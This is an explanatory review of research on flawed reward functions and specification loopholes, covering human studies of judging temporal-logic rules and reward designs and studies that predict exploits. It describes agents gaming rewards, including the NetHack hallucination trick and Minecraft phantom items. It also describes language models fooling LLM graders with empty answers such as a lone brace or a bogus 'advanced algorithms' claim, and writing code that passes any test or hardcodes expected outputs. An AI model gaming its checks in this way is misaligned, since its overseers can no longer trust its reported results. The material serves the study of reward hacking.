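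The results cast doubt on some of the reference rewards. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot has to walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward. The robots flailed wildly, and raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To check whether this was an oddity of the training, the researchers wrote two simple policies by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much as the trained ones.

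The only two raters were also authors on the study, and naturalness is partly a matter of taste. Across all the simulations, they agreed much less about naturalness than about whether a robot had completed its task. A robot that flails across the floor has arguably still walked, and whoever wrote the reference reward may not have cared how it looked. The handwritten policies are stronger evidence, because a robot that rocks in place is clearly neither walking nor crawling. Another robot, which had to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with a force of over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a second measure in the same benchmark, which represents human preferences.

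The study also tested 30 design choices that earlier researchers or its own authors had proposed for such systems, including how much feedback the model sees and which version of a policy to keep. Only four clearly helped, and several that the authors had expected to help made little difference, though some of the others may have effects too small to detect. These tests don't concern loopholes directly, but they are a rare side-by-side test of many of the field's intuitions about reward design.

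### What the failure rates mean

Unlike collections of anecdotes, these studies give a failure rate, because the researchers know how many reward functions they examined and counted every failure. Faulty reward functions are common even when trained people work on small problems, so people's habit of retelling good stories is not the only reason such faults seem common.

The failure rates in these studies depend on the task. In Booth and colleagues' study, the same 30 reward functions failed 17 percent of the time when food and water were in neighbouring corners of a small grid and 53 percent of the time when they were in opposite corners, so there is little point in looking for a single rate that describes designers in general. Researchers who study mistakes also tend to choose tasks on which people make them. Several of the studies share authors, particularly Knox and Booth, so they are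 not fully independent.

The studies also count faulty objectives without measuring whether people foresaw the faults. A participant who avoided the drinking loophole by setting that number to zero counts as a success, whether they saw the loophole or chose zero by luck. None of the studies asked people to write down, before submitting, how their reward function might go wrong. The closest record is Booth and colleagues' notes on what participants said.

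### Errors that arithmetic could have caught

Many of these faults could have been found with simple arithmetic. Finding P25's took one division, and finding the preference for crashing took one subtraction. Knox and colleagues offer eight checks for reward functions, five of which require no training. A designer can look for rewards that encourage a method instead of a result, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. The designer can also compare the returns of a good and a bad outcome, calculate the risk tolerance that the reward implies, and look for things that the reward leaves out or counts twice. A sixth check, for loopholes that a system has learned to use, starts with watching the system's behaviour. The other two concern how designers work and what they report.

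In the Lunar Lander study, the computer calculated the return of every clip for the practitioners, but four of the five who had only those returns to work from still seem to have failed. A calculation can compare only the behaviours that somebody puts into it, and an agent in training can find others. Similarly, anyone could have scored the rocking robot's policy without training anything, but they would have had to think of that policy first.

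Some behaviours are easy to think of, however. A designer can always ask what the system would earn by doing nothing, or by repeating the easiest rewarded action until time runs out. Asking those two questions would have exposed the flaws in P25's reward function and in the seven that favoured the crash. Finding the flaw in P23's would have taken more care, because the answer depends on how far away the food is and how often thirst interrupts the trip. Researchers are also developing methods that do some of the arithmetic for designers. For example, *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process that sets the reward values from people's choices between outcomes.

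## Experiments on people who judge a specification they are given

Writing an objective requires turning a wish into a formula, while judging someone else's objective requires deciding whether following the finished formula would achieve what people want. A judge has no pride in the formula and can set out to find faults, but doesn't know why each term is there, which situations the author had in mind, or which alternatives they tried and dropped. Anyone assessing a goal that an AI system had reported would be in the same position.

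Researchers have mostly tested judges without comparing them with people who wrote the same objective, so it is unclear which group foresees loopholes better overall. Several of the experiments use a rule that a robot's plans must obey, rather than a score for the robot to maximize. A loophole in such a rule is a plan that obeys it but fails to achieve the intended goal.

### Rules for capture the flag

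In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for a simple game of capture the flag. To win, a blue team moving around a grid has to reach a flag and bring it back to its home region while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Participants saw a starting position and a rule for the blue team's plans, and had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. They could answer that the rule was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could obey it, or that it was invalid because some plan could obey it and still lose.

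The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60, and rated their confidence in each answer. The rules appeared as raw formulas, as decision trees, or as text with English words in place of the symbols and each condition on its own line. Before the test, participants learned the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned $5 for finishing and about 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the most correct answers.

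An invented rule shows what they were up against. Suppose the game lasts 30 steps and the blue team has a single robot, which starts at home. In this notation, $G_{[0,30]}$ means "at every step from 0 to 30" and $F_{[0,30]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 30". The rule is

$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{clear of red}) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,30]}(\text{at the flag}).$$

The rule requires the robot to always stay clear of red and to reach the flag at some point. A robot that walks to the flag and stands there until time runs out obeys this rule but doesn't win, because it never brings the flag home. The rule still sounds safe because it covers both the danger and the target.

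The obvious repair is to add $F_{[0,30]}(\text{at home})$. That changes nothing, because the robot is at home at step 0 and has therefore met the new condition before it moves. The rule has to say that the return comes after the visit to the flag:

$$G_{[0,30]}(\text{clear of red}) \;\wedge\; F_{[0,15]}\bigl(\text{at the flag} \;\wedge\; F_{[0,15]}(\text{at home})\bigr).$$

Now the robot must reach the flag within 15 steps and be at home within 15 steps of reaching it. The rules in the experiment had 17 to 49 symbols, and MIT News (2023) reports that none was longer than a paragraph.

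### A tendency to approve

Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 answers right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would score about 33 percent, but approving every rule would score about 50 percent because half of the 60 rules were valid.

Participants were much more likely to approve an invalid rule, one that permitted a loss, than to reject a valid one. They judged more than half of the valid rules correctly but less than half of the invalid ones, and the effect was large. Since valid and invalid rules were equally common, the overall score of 45 percent means that participants identified less than about 40 percent of the invalid rules.

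Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. With the first invented rule, a judge can easily picture a robot that avoids red, takes the flag and goes home. That plan obeys the rule and wins, but the question is whether every plan that obeys the rule wins, and one winning plan is very little evidence about the rest. A single losing plan that obeys the rule would show that the answer is no. A robot that can stay put or move in four directions has $5^{30}$, or roughly $10^{21}$, possible sequences of moves over 30 steps, which is too many to check by hand. So a judge has to look for a losing plan or find a general argument that there is none.

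The answers alone don't prove that participants stopped at the first winning plan. Some may have said yes because they were confused. Participants also couldn't know how many of the rules were valid, whereas someone who checks rules for a living might have learned to be suspicious.

The format of the rule made no significant difference, even though participants preferred the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Longer and more deeply nested rules tended to be slightly harder, but not significantly so.

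Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such notations. Greater familiarity correlated weakly with better scores (0.28). The thirteen were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Across the whole sample, people were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost no help in telling which judgments were correct.

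Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. They found 25, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Asking judges to show their work

If judges stop at the first winning plan, making them work through more examples might help. Hurley, Paleja, Siu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. In their simpler game, a blue robot has to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants judged ten rules, each with its own map, as either valid or invalid. They earned $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

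One group only gave answers. A second group also had to support each answer by drawing plans on the map. Calling a rule valid required three plans that obeyed it and won, and calling it invalid required one plan that obeyed it and lost. A third group did the same, but software rejected any plan that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62 | 20 |
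| Drew plans | 66 | 36 |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67 | 40 |

All three groups beat the 50 percent expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The figures exclude eight people who had evidently given up, which left only about 15 people in each group. The results are also consistent with a true gain of ten points from drawing plans. Still, participants who drew plans spent nearly twice as long on the task, with little measured benefit.

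In the group without feedback, 34 percent of the plans people drew broke the rule they were meant to obey. On valid rules, people who drew correct plans gave better answers. But on invalid rules, people who wrongly approved the rule were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn plans that obeyed it. They had understood the rule well enough to follow it, then took a few successes as proof that it was safe. Some of the people who rightly rejected a rule based their answer on a mistake, because the losing plan they had drawn was one the rule forbade.

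The instructions may partly explain this, since asking for three winning plans before an approval invites people to look for winning plans. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that drawing examples may have focused people on a small part of what a rule allowed.

One participant instead pretended that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it. After ruling out that the robot could be caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the target in time. The question calls for this kind of search for losing plans, but the study does not report whether this participant scored better than the others. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding such cases, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.

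The follow-up did not clearly reproduce the tendency to approve, as whether a rule was valid no longer predicted whether people judged it correctly. The new game, the two-way choice or the extra work that an approval required in two of the groups could explain the difference. The follow-up reproduced the finding about confidence more clearly, as people in all three groups were about equally confident when right and when wrong.

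### Reading a rule and writing one

Some of these errors may have come from misreading the rules rather than failing to see their consequences. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such misreadings after two of them attended a roboticist's talk that included a short introduction to temporal logic. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the subject.

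The team gave students and researchers short formulas in linear temporal logic, which is closely related to the notation in Siu's experiment, and asked them to say in English what each one meant. They also asked them to write formulas for English sentences. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later repeated the exercise with other groups, some of which used a version of the logic for sequences that end (*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*). The table shows the share of wrong answers, with the 2022 study in the first three rows.

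| Group | Errors in reading (%) | Errors in writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic students, 2021 | 23 | 47 |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15 | 28 |
| Logic students, 2022 | 24 | 47 |
| Computer science students, 2023 | 16 | 21 |
| Computer science students, 2024 | 16 | 25 |
| Mostly attendees of a specialist symposium, 2023 | 20 | 34 |
| Engineering class, after reading the textbook | 48 | 66 |
| The same class, after a lecture | 39 | 63 |

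In all eight rows, people made fewer mistakes in reading than in writing. In this respect a judge has an easier job than an author, though the size of the gap in any one row means little because the two tasks used different questions. The specialists still misread about one formula in five.

Readers in the 2022 study added an "always" or "eventually" that the formula lacked more often than they overlooked one it contained. One formula meant only that if a light is red now, it will be red three steps from now. Four researchers and four students read it as applying at every moment. A judge who makes this mistake believes the rule forbids things it allows, and is likely to miss a loophole.

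Another formula said that whenever the light is red, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the step after. Several people wrote that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also obeys the formula. Greenman and colleagues suspect a kind of confirmation bias. They think people might have avoided the error if the question had also asked for one sequence that obeys the formula and one that breaks it. Hurley and colleagues' results make this less certain, although their participants only had to draw plans that obeyed the rule.

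Other misreadings make a rule look weaker than it is. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides about these errors, uses the example "no cookie until the homework is done". In the logic, this rule requires the homework to get done eventually. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 mistakenly thought that an "until" rule allows the awaited event never to happen. A judge who made this mistake would worry about a child who never does the homework, which the rule already forbids. Readers also sometimes believe that the first condition must end when the second begins, so that the child has to get a cookie as soon as the homework is done, but the rule doesn't restrict what happens after that.

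Translating a rule into English removes unfamiliar symbols but may cause other problems. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Rick Vinter, who tested computer scientists trained in the notation Z. These participants often relied on the shortcuts of everyday conversation instead of strict logic, especially when a formula referred to real things. Hurley and colleagues cite this work as their reason for not offering a full English translation, though they did write out words such as "always" and "eventually".

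### Judging a reward function

Judging a reward function is harder than judging a rule because the judge has to predict which behaviour scores best, but easier in that a bad behaviour matters only if the optimizer would settle on it. Eleven practitioners made this kind of judgment for the Hungry Thirsty task and picked the better of two reward functions only 65 percent of the time. They had all passed a quiz on the task and played it, and they knew which of 12 video clips an expert preferred.

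Individual results varied widely around the average. According to Muslimani and colleagues, three of the 11 practitioners chose correctly every time without help, while six did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function". Siu and colleagues had proposed asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they could not simply approve the one in front of them. The 11 practitioners had a choice of that kind, and many still struggled.

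They did far better when a computer worked out part of the answer. It calculated the return of each clip under both reward functions and compared the resulting rankings with the expert's. If $P$ is the number of pairs of clips that the reward function and the expert rank the same way, and $Q$ the number they rank in opposite ways, the score without ties is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}.$$

The score runs from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Four clips make six pairs, so agreement on five of them gives $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Practitioners chose correctly 93 percent of the time with this score, and 95 percent when they also had a chart of the rankings. However, this help depended on a reliable ranking. The "expert" was the task's own measure of success, so its rankings always matched what was wanted.

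Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah have studied how well people understand a robot's reward function after somebody explains it to them. They proposed such experiments in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), noting that a person who knows every feature and weight in a reward function might still be unable to turn them into a plan. In the experiments they reported in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), people understood less and had to work harder when the reward had more features. Showing people the reward directly worked well however many features it had. Simplified summaries worked next best, and they reduced the workload in complex cases.

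This result is more encouraging than those on temporal logic, but it depends on what counts as understanding. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) analysed four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's and found two separate components. The first is knowing what the reward contains and how much each part weighs, and the second is knowing what the robot should do to score well. A judge looking for loopholes needs the second, but a person can be weak on it while being strong on the first.

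People without technical training may need several kinds of explanation at once. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 non-experts with an agent that played a simple strategy game. Some participants saw which parts of the screen mattered to the agent, some saw bars showing the types of reward it predicted, and some saw both. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those given no explanation.

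### Time, notation and tools

The temporal-logic experiments were easier than real work. The games were tiny, the opponents stood still and the rules were short. Most importantly, every judge knew exactly what the intended goal was. People who check a household robot or a self-driving car have to decide for themselves what would count as a bad outcome, including outcomes nobody has mentioned.

In other ways the experiments were unusually hard. Most participants were new to the notation. In the follow-up, those who only answered spent about two minutes on each rule, and those who drew plans spent about four. Hurley and colleagues also deliberately made their rules difficult by writing them as map coordinates. They explain that wording a rule as "always stay more than two squares from red and eventually reach the target" would have made the task trivial. Some errors must therefore have come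 from mismatching coordinates and squares rather than from poor foresight. A mistake also cost participants no more than a couple of dollars.

The judges had no software to search for losing plans. Engineers who use temporal logic can run a model checker, a program that proves whether every behaviour allowed by a rule has some property. A model checker could have determined whether every plan allowed by a rule would win these games, because winning has a precise definition. Hurley and colleagues say they deliberately treated winning as though nobody could write it down, to represent the vaguer goals people have for real robots. When nobody can state the intended goal precisely, a model checker has nothing to check the rule against, so a person has to judge.

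Software can still help that person by producing examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns a safety standard for automated driving into formulas, describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates behaviours for a formula so that users can compare them with what they meant. Even with backgrounds in logic, the researchers found it useful for correcting their own drafts, though they did not show this in a controlled test. Hurley and colleagues propose that software also pick out behaviours that only just obey a rule, since loopholes may be easier to spot there.

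*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that does not require the user to read formulas. A program starts with a large set of candidate formulas, sometimes millions, and shows the user one behaviour at a time. The user says whether the behaviour is acceptable and can answer questions about it in ordinary language. Each verdict rules out every formula that disagrees with it. The method assumes that the user can recognize an unacceptable behaviour on seeing it, which is much easier than thinking of it in advance.

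## What decides which loopholes are found, and how far that can be predicted

An optimizer tries far more behaviours than a person could imagine, so it will find some loopholes that the designer would almost certainly not think of. But it doesn't try everything, and which loopholes it finds depends on the objective, where it starts and how well it searches. A designer can measure some of this before training. Two studies from autumn 2026 took such measurements and predicted exploits fairly well, but only exploits of kinds that someone had already described.

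### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a policy produces some behaviour with probability $p$ on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A behaviour that appears on average once in 100,000 attempts has a 99.995 percent chance of appearing at least once in a million attempts, and a 0.1 percent chance in a hundred. If a designer's ideas are no better than random attempts, a designer who imagines a hundred behaviours will very likely miss it.

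Designers' ideas are better than random in some ways. A designer can immediately ask how much reward the system would get by standing still, while a policy that acts at random might never stand still for a whole run. But people mostly imagine behaviour that makes sense to them. Karl Sims could have listed a hundred ways for a creature to walk without listing one in which it falls over, and more ideas of the same kind would not have helped him much.

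Small tests miss rare behaviour too. If a language model gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test questions, its true rate could still be 0.3 percent, because about one in 20 such tests would find nothing at that rate. A million uses would then produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts such risks from a small test by estimating how likely each question is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not produced one yet. A few questions are much riskier than the rest, and the risk of the worst one follows a regular upward trend as more questions are added. When the team extended this trend from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The team had to decide beforehand which behaviour to look for, such as giving instructions for making chlorine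 gas.

Training differs from testing because it changes the policy. If a rare behaviour scores well, reinforcement learning makes it more common, so it receives more reward and can eventually become dominant. But the behaviour must first appear and receive some reward, and some behaviours are so unlikely at the start that no practical amount of training would reach them. Layzell had this problem when his random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillated.

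### Loopholes that only a better search reaches

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that researchers use to test learning agents. In one standard task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. According to *Motif* (2023), no method had made meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations from human players.

Klissarov and colleagues, who developed the Motif system, had a language model compare messages that the game displays, such as "The door opens.", and choose the ones that seemed to show progress. They turned these choices into a reward and added it to the agent's reward for finding the Oracle. The agent then succeeded in about 30 percent of games, but the researchers watched it play and saw that it almost never went past the first level.

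Instead of descending, the agent stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate it. To a hallucinating player, monsters look like other characters from the game. The agent then approached another monster, avoided attacking it and tried to survive until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success detected an Oracle next to the agent and marked the task complete.

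Some invented numbers show why weaker agents had left this loophole alone. Say the exploit takes five steps: surviving until a mold appears, killing it, eating it, sparing the next monster and outliving the encounter. An agent that manages each step one time in 50 will complete all five about once in 300 million games:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-9}.$$

If a better agent manages each step one time in five, it will complete all the steps about once in 3,000 games. Being ten times more likely to succeed at each step makes it 100,000 times more likely to find the exploit. The language model's reward encouraged exploring, fighting and staying alive, which are the skills these steps require.

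An experienced NetHack player knows that hallucination changes how monsters look, so somebody could have predicted the exploit from the rules of the game. Earlier results would not have helped, because an agent that cannot survive long enough to use a loophole fails in the same way whether or not the loophole exists. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of loopholes just because earlier methods found none. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they easily fixed it by counting the Oracle as found only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still did well on the revised task, although it succeeded less often.

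In the same experiments, the researchers reworded the instructions to the language model while keeping the meaning very similar. The agent trained with the new wording went down into the dungeon and looked for the Oracle, as they had wanted. A designer could therefore know the task's reward, the rules of NetHack and the training method, and still have no way of telling which of two near-synonymous instructions would lead to the exploit.

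A better search does not always favour exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI researchers trained to play Minecraft, first by imitating a large collection of videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. The reward counted items that appeared in the agent's inventory. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears there without having been made, and the player can't use it. The agent learned to collect rewards for these phantom items, so it never had the real crafting table it needed to make better tools.

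The researchers also tried a version that had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games, when players make a lot of basic tools, and it did not exploit the glitch. The researchers think it was already so good at making real items that it was less likely to discover the fake ones. An agent that can use real tools to earn later rewards also misses out on those rewards if it fakes the tools. So whether the agent learned the exploit depended on its starting policy, even though the game and the reward were the same.

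Alexander Pan and colleagues had already measured the effect of capability more systematically in 2022, comparing agents that differed in network size, length of training, precision of actions and noise in observations. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. In some cases, agents that passed a certain level of capability suddenly began to behave differently, and their true reward fell sharply. So even if true performance improves across a series of weaker agents, a designer can be badly wrong to expect the next agent to continue the trend.

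### Predicting the first exploit

If the starting policy matters so much, a designer might measure it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for a small language model that learned to solve maths problems. Another language model graded each answer by comparing it with the correct one. Earlier research had shown that such graders sometimes accept answers with no mathematics in them, such as a single opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues listed 14 such patterns and asked which one a model in training would exploit first.

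A pattern can grow only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates and called the result the pattern's exposure. With $N$ answers per training step,

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the grader wrongly accepts it. Exposure is the number of rewards per step that the pattern can expect to earn when training begins.

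In one run with 256 answers per step, the two main candidate loopholes were a boast that "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer was correct and a claim that unspecified theorems proved it. The policy produced the boast in 2.13 percent of answers, and the grader accepted it 61 percent of the time. The claim about theorems was rarer, at 0.59 percent, but the grader accepted it 90 percent of the time.

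$$\text{boast: } 256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad \text{theorems: } 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4$$

Someone who had tested only the grader would have worried more about the theorems than the boast. Based on exposure, the boast was the greater concern, and it did take over first, at step 60. Lyu and colleagues had predicted that this would happen at step 82, with a 90 percent range from 44 to 153.

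The team counted a pattern as exploited once the grader-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. Twelve of the 36 main runs reached that point. In four further runs, the team blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a designer might after finding a flaw. In another six, it planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure would disagree with one of the two rates used to calculate it. The table shows how often each measure identified the first exploit.

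| Type of run | Runs with an exploit | Exposure right | Grader's error rate right | Policy's habits right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Lyu and colleagues recorded the exposure scores before each run, so hindsight could not have influenced them. Their record, which includes the wrong prediction, is close to the log of predictions that the collections of anecdotes lack. Each prediction named a mechanism, so it also meets the standard for specific foresight. To make the predictions, the designers took 4,000 samples from the starting policy, about five percent as many as a training run uses, and tested the grader on 471 problems.

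Reading the objective would not have been enough to predict which loopholes would work. Several graders had instructions to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. One of them, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B, still accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7 percent of the problems. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, had the same instructions but accepted each of the patterns on at most 1.5 percent of the problems.

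Overall accuracy was also a poor guide to which grader would be harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a specially trained grader with the model it was based on. The trained grader was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 against 93.3 percent), but it accepted the opening brace on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained grader in all three runs and the original in only one.

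### Why rewards differ in value

Exposure treats every reward as equal, which isn't quite right. In the form of reinforcement learning that Lyu and colleagues used, the policy answers each problem eight times, and training compares each answer with the other seven. If the grader accepts a share $q$ of the eight, the boost to an accepted answer is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer gets a boost of 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, and 0.7 if it is one of five. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only accepted answer, so the policy learns a lot from it. All of the exploits in the main runs occurred in training on hard problems. Twelve runs used easy problems with the same planted patterns, and none led to an exploit. Thaman's tests also found more cheating on harder tasks, though those models had already finished training.

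The same mechanism explains the one wrong prediction. A fake system message ranked first by exposure, but the pattern that won ranked third. The grader accepted the fake message 30 percent of the time, hardly more than the 26 percent acceptance rate for the policy's answers overall, so training did little to encourage it.

Exposure also doesn't help predict what happens after the first exploit. Once one pattern fills most of the eight answers, another can grow only if the grader accepts it more often. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the other pattern later took over, and each time it had the higher error rate. So although the grader's error rate was a weaker guide than exposure to the first exploit, it was a better guide to what might replace it. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had previously taken over, a different one did so only 10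 and 20 steps later than the original had. Some repairs in evolution and reinforcement learning failed in much the same way.

The main weakness of the study is that the researchers had to plant the patterns. Before they did so, only 19 of 174,760 answers from their model fitted any of the 14. Even if the grader had accepted every one, the patterns together would have earned

$$256 \times \frac{19}{174{,}760} \approx 0.03$$

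rewards per step, or about eight in a run of 300 steps. In the main runs, a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before it counted as exploited. So the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that included the patterns. In the main runs, these made up about a quarter of the examples, far more than a developer would let through by accident. The six runs with two patterns used only 3 to 3.8 percent, which is closer to the 1.2 percent in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

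The perfect scores also come from fewer independent tests than it seems, because the 12 main runs with an exploit started from only three different policies. In the six runs with two patterns, the researchers went ahead only if the leading pattern's exposure was at least 1.3 times that of the next one, which excluded cases where the two were close. All the results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, working on maths problems with whole-number answers. Larger models may find patterns that nobody has listed.

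If a designer only wants to know which patterns are at risk, testing the grader alone may work nearly as well as measuring exposure. Across 24 of the main runs, Lyu and colleagues checked how often each measure ranked a pattern that the policy exploited above one that it didn't. Exposure did so 97.4 percent of the time and the grader's error rate 93.7 percent. The policy's habits matter more when a designer wants to know which of several serious flaws the policy will exploit first.

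### Predicting when an exploit takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) started with a known loophole and tried to predict the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers would exploit it. They trained small language models to solve programming problems in two environments. In one, the instructions mention a function that will test the solution but don't show it, so the model can write its own function that passes anything. In the other, the model can see a few example tests and write code that just returns the answers to those.

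How often the model exploited the loophole before training did not reliably predict how soon the exploit would take over. Some policies that exploited it often at first took longer to reach the halfway point than others that rarely did. This seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues, who found that exploits with higher exposure took over sooner. But their runs nearly all used the same training settings, apart from the difficulty of the problems, which mattered a great deal. Deng and colleagues varied the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and each changed the timing. Even repeated runs with identical settings reached the halfway point at different times.

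Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator, also called SimHack. For each programming problem, it stores the probability that the model will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each step, it draws some answers at random and then adjusts the probabilities, including those for other problems, since a model that learns to cheat on one problem may cheat more on others. They fitted these adjustments to ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used the simulator to predict runs of a model with 4 billion.

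The simulator's predictions of the typical halfway point were off by 11.3 percent on eight combinations of settings that were new to the simulator. Its ranking of the settings by how soon exploits would take over had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Predictions based on five real runs with the settings in question were off by 23.5 percent, because the timing varied so much from run to run.

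A designer could use some of the results without the simulator. Exploits took over sooner when the model gave more answers to each problem, as expected, since more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to turn up and earn a reward. They also took over sooner when training went from easy problems to hard ones, as it often does. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because that order leaves a long stretch of hard problems at the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploits.

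The researchers also used SimHack to choose four problem orderings that it predicted would be safer. In real training, exploits took almost twice as long to dominate with these as with four standard orderings. The chosen orderings only delayed the exploits, but a designer who knows roughly how long the delay will last can stop training before it ends.

The simulator needs real runs in which models have already exploited the loophole, and a program that can recognize the exploit. Deng and colleagues had both because they had chosen the two loopholes themselves. Someone who looked only at how often each behaviour occurred could still be misled. In the environment with visible tests, most of the wrong answers that passed those tests were just faulty programs. Only a few had obviously copied in the expected results, but copying later became the dominant behaviour.

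### Methods that expect designers to make mistakes

A designer who can't predict a loophole might build a system that doesn't take the objective too literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer presumably chose a reward that works in the situations they had in mind, so the robot should treat it as strong evidence in those situations and weaker evidence in others.

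"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward with those two surfaces in mind. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice forgot to consider. If it follows her reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

To avoid this, the robot considers many possible true rewards and asks how well each would explain Alice's choice. Let $\tilde{r}$ be the reward she wrote and $r^*$ a candidate for what she wants. The method assumes that

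$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V},$$

where $V$ is how much true reward the robot would be expected to earn by following $\tilde{r}$ in the environment Alice had in mind, and $\beta$ is larger the better she is thought to be at writing rewards. Her environment had no lava. A candidate that punishes lava and one that ignores it therefore give the same $V$, and her written reward is no evidence for one over the other. If the robot thought them equally plausible to begin with, it still does.

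The robot then chooses the route with the best worst case. Suppose it loses one point per step and can take either a six-step route, with two steps over lava, or a 12-step detour. Each step on lava might take away ten extra points or none.

| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Over the lava | −6 | −26 |
| Around it | −12 | −12 |

A robot that follows Alice's reward literally goes over the lava, while a cautious one compares −26 with −12 and goes around. In simulations, robots using the method crossed lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. The method worked less well when Alice's reward relied on a program that first sorted the terrain into her categories, because the robot then had more trouble working out which rewards would explain her choice.

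Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious would avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also fails if the true reward is not among the candidates, and the experiments used simulated designers instead of people.

A further problem for loopholes in particular is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works well in the environment it was written for. In CoastRunners, that environment already included the lagoon and its targets, so a robot using this method could take the high score for circling as a sign that the designers wanted it to circle. Many of the faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study likewise failed in layouts that the participants could have trained on. Inverse reward design protects against situations the designer never considered, but not against misjudging what the reward would encourage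 in a situation the designer did consider.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, dealt with this by having the designer revise the reward repeatedly. After each version, a program works out what the true reward might be, looks for a new situation that would best narrow the possibilities, and shows it to the designer. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward. The situations the program picks tend to be ones in which the current reward fails, even though it does not search for failures directly.

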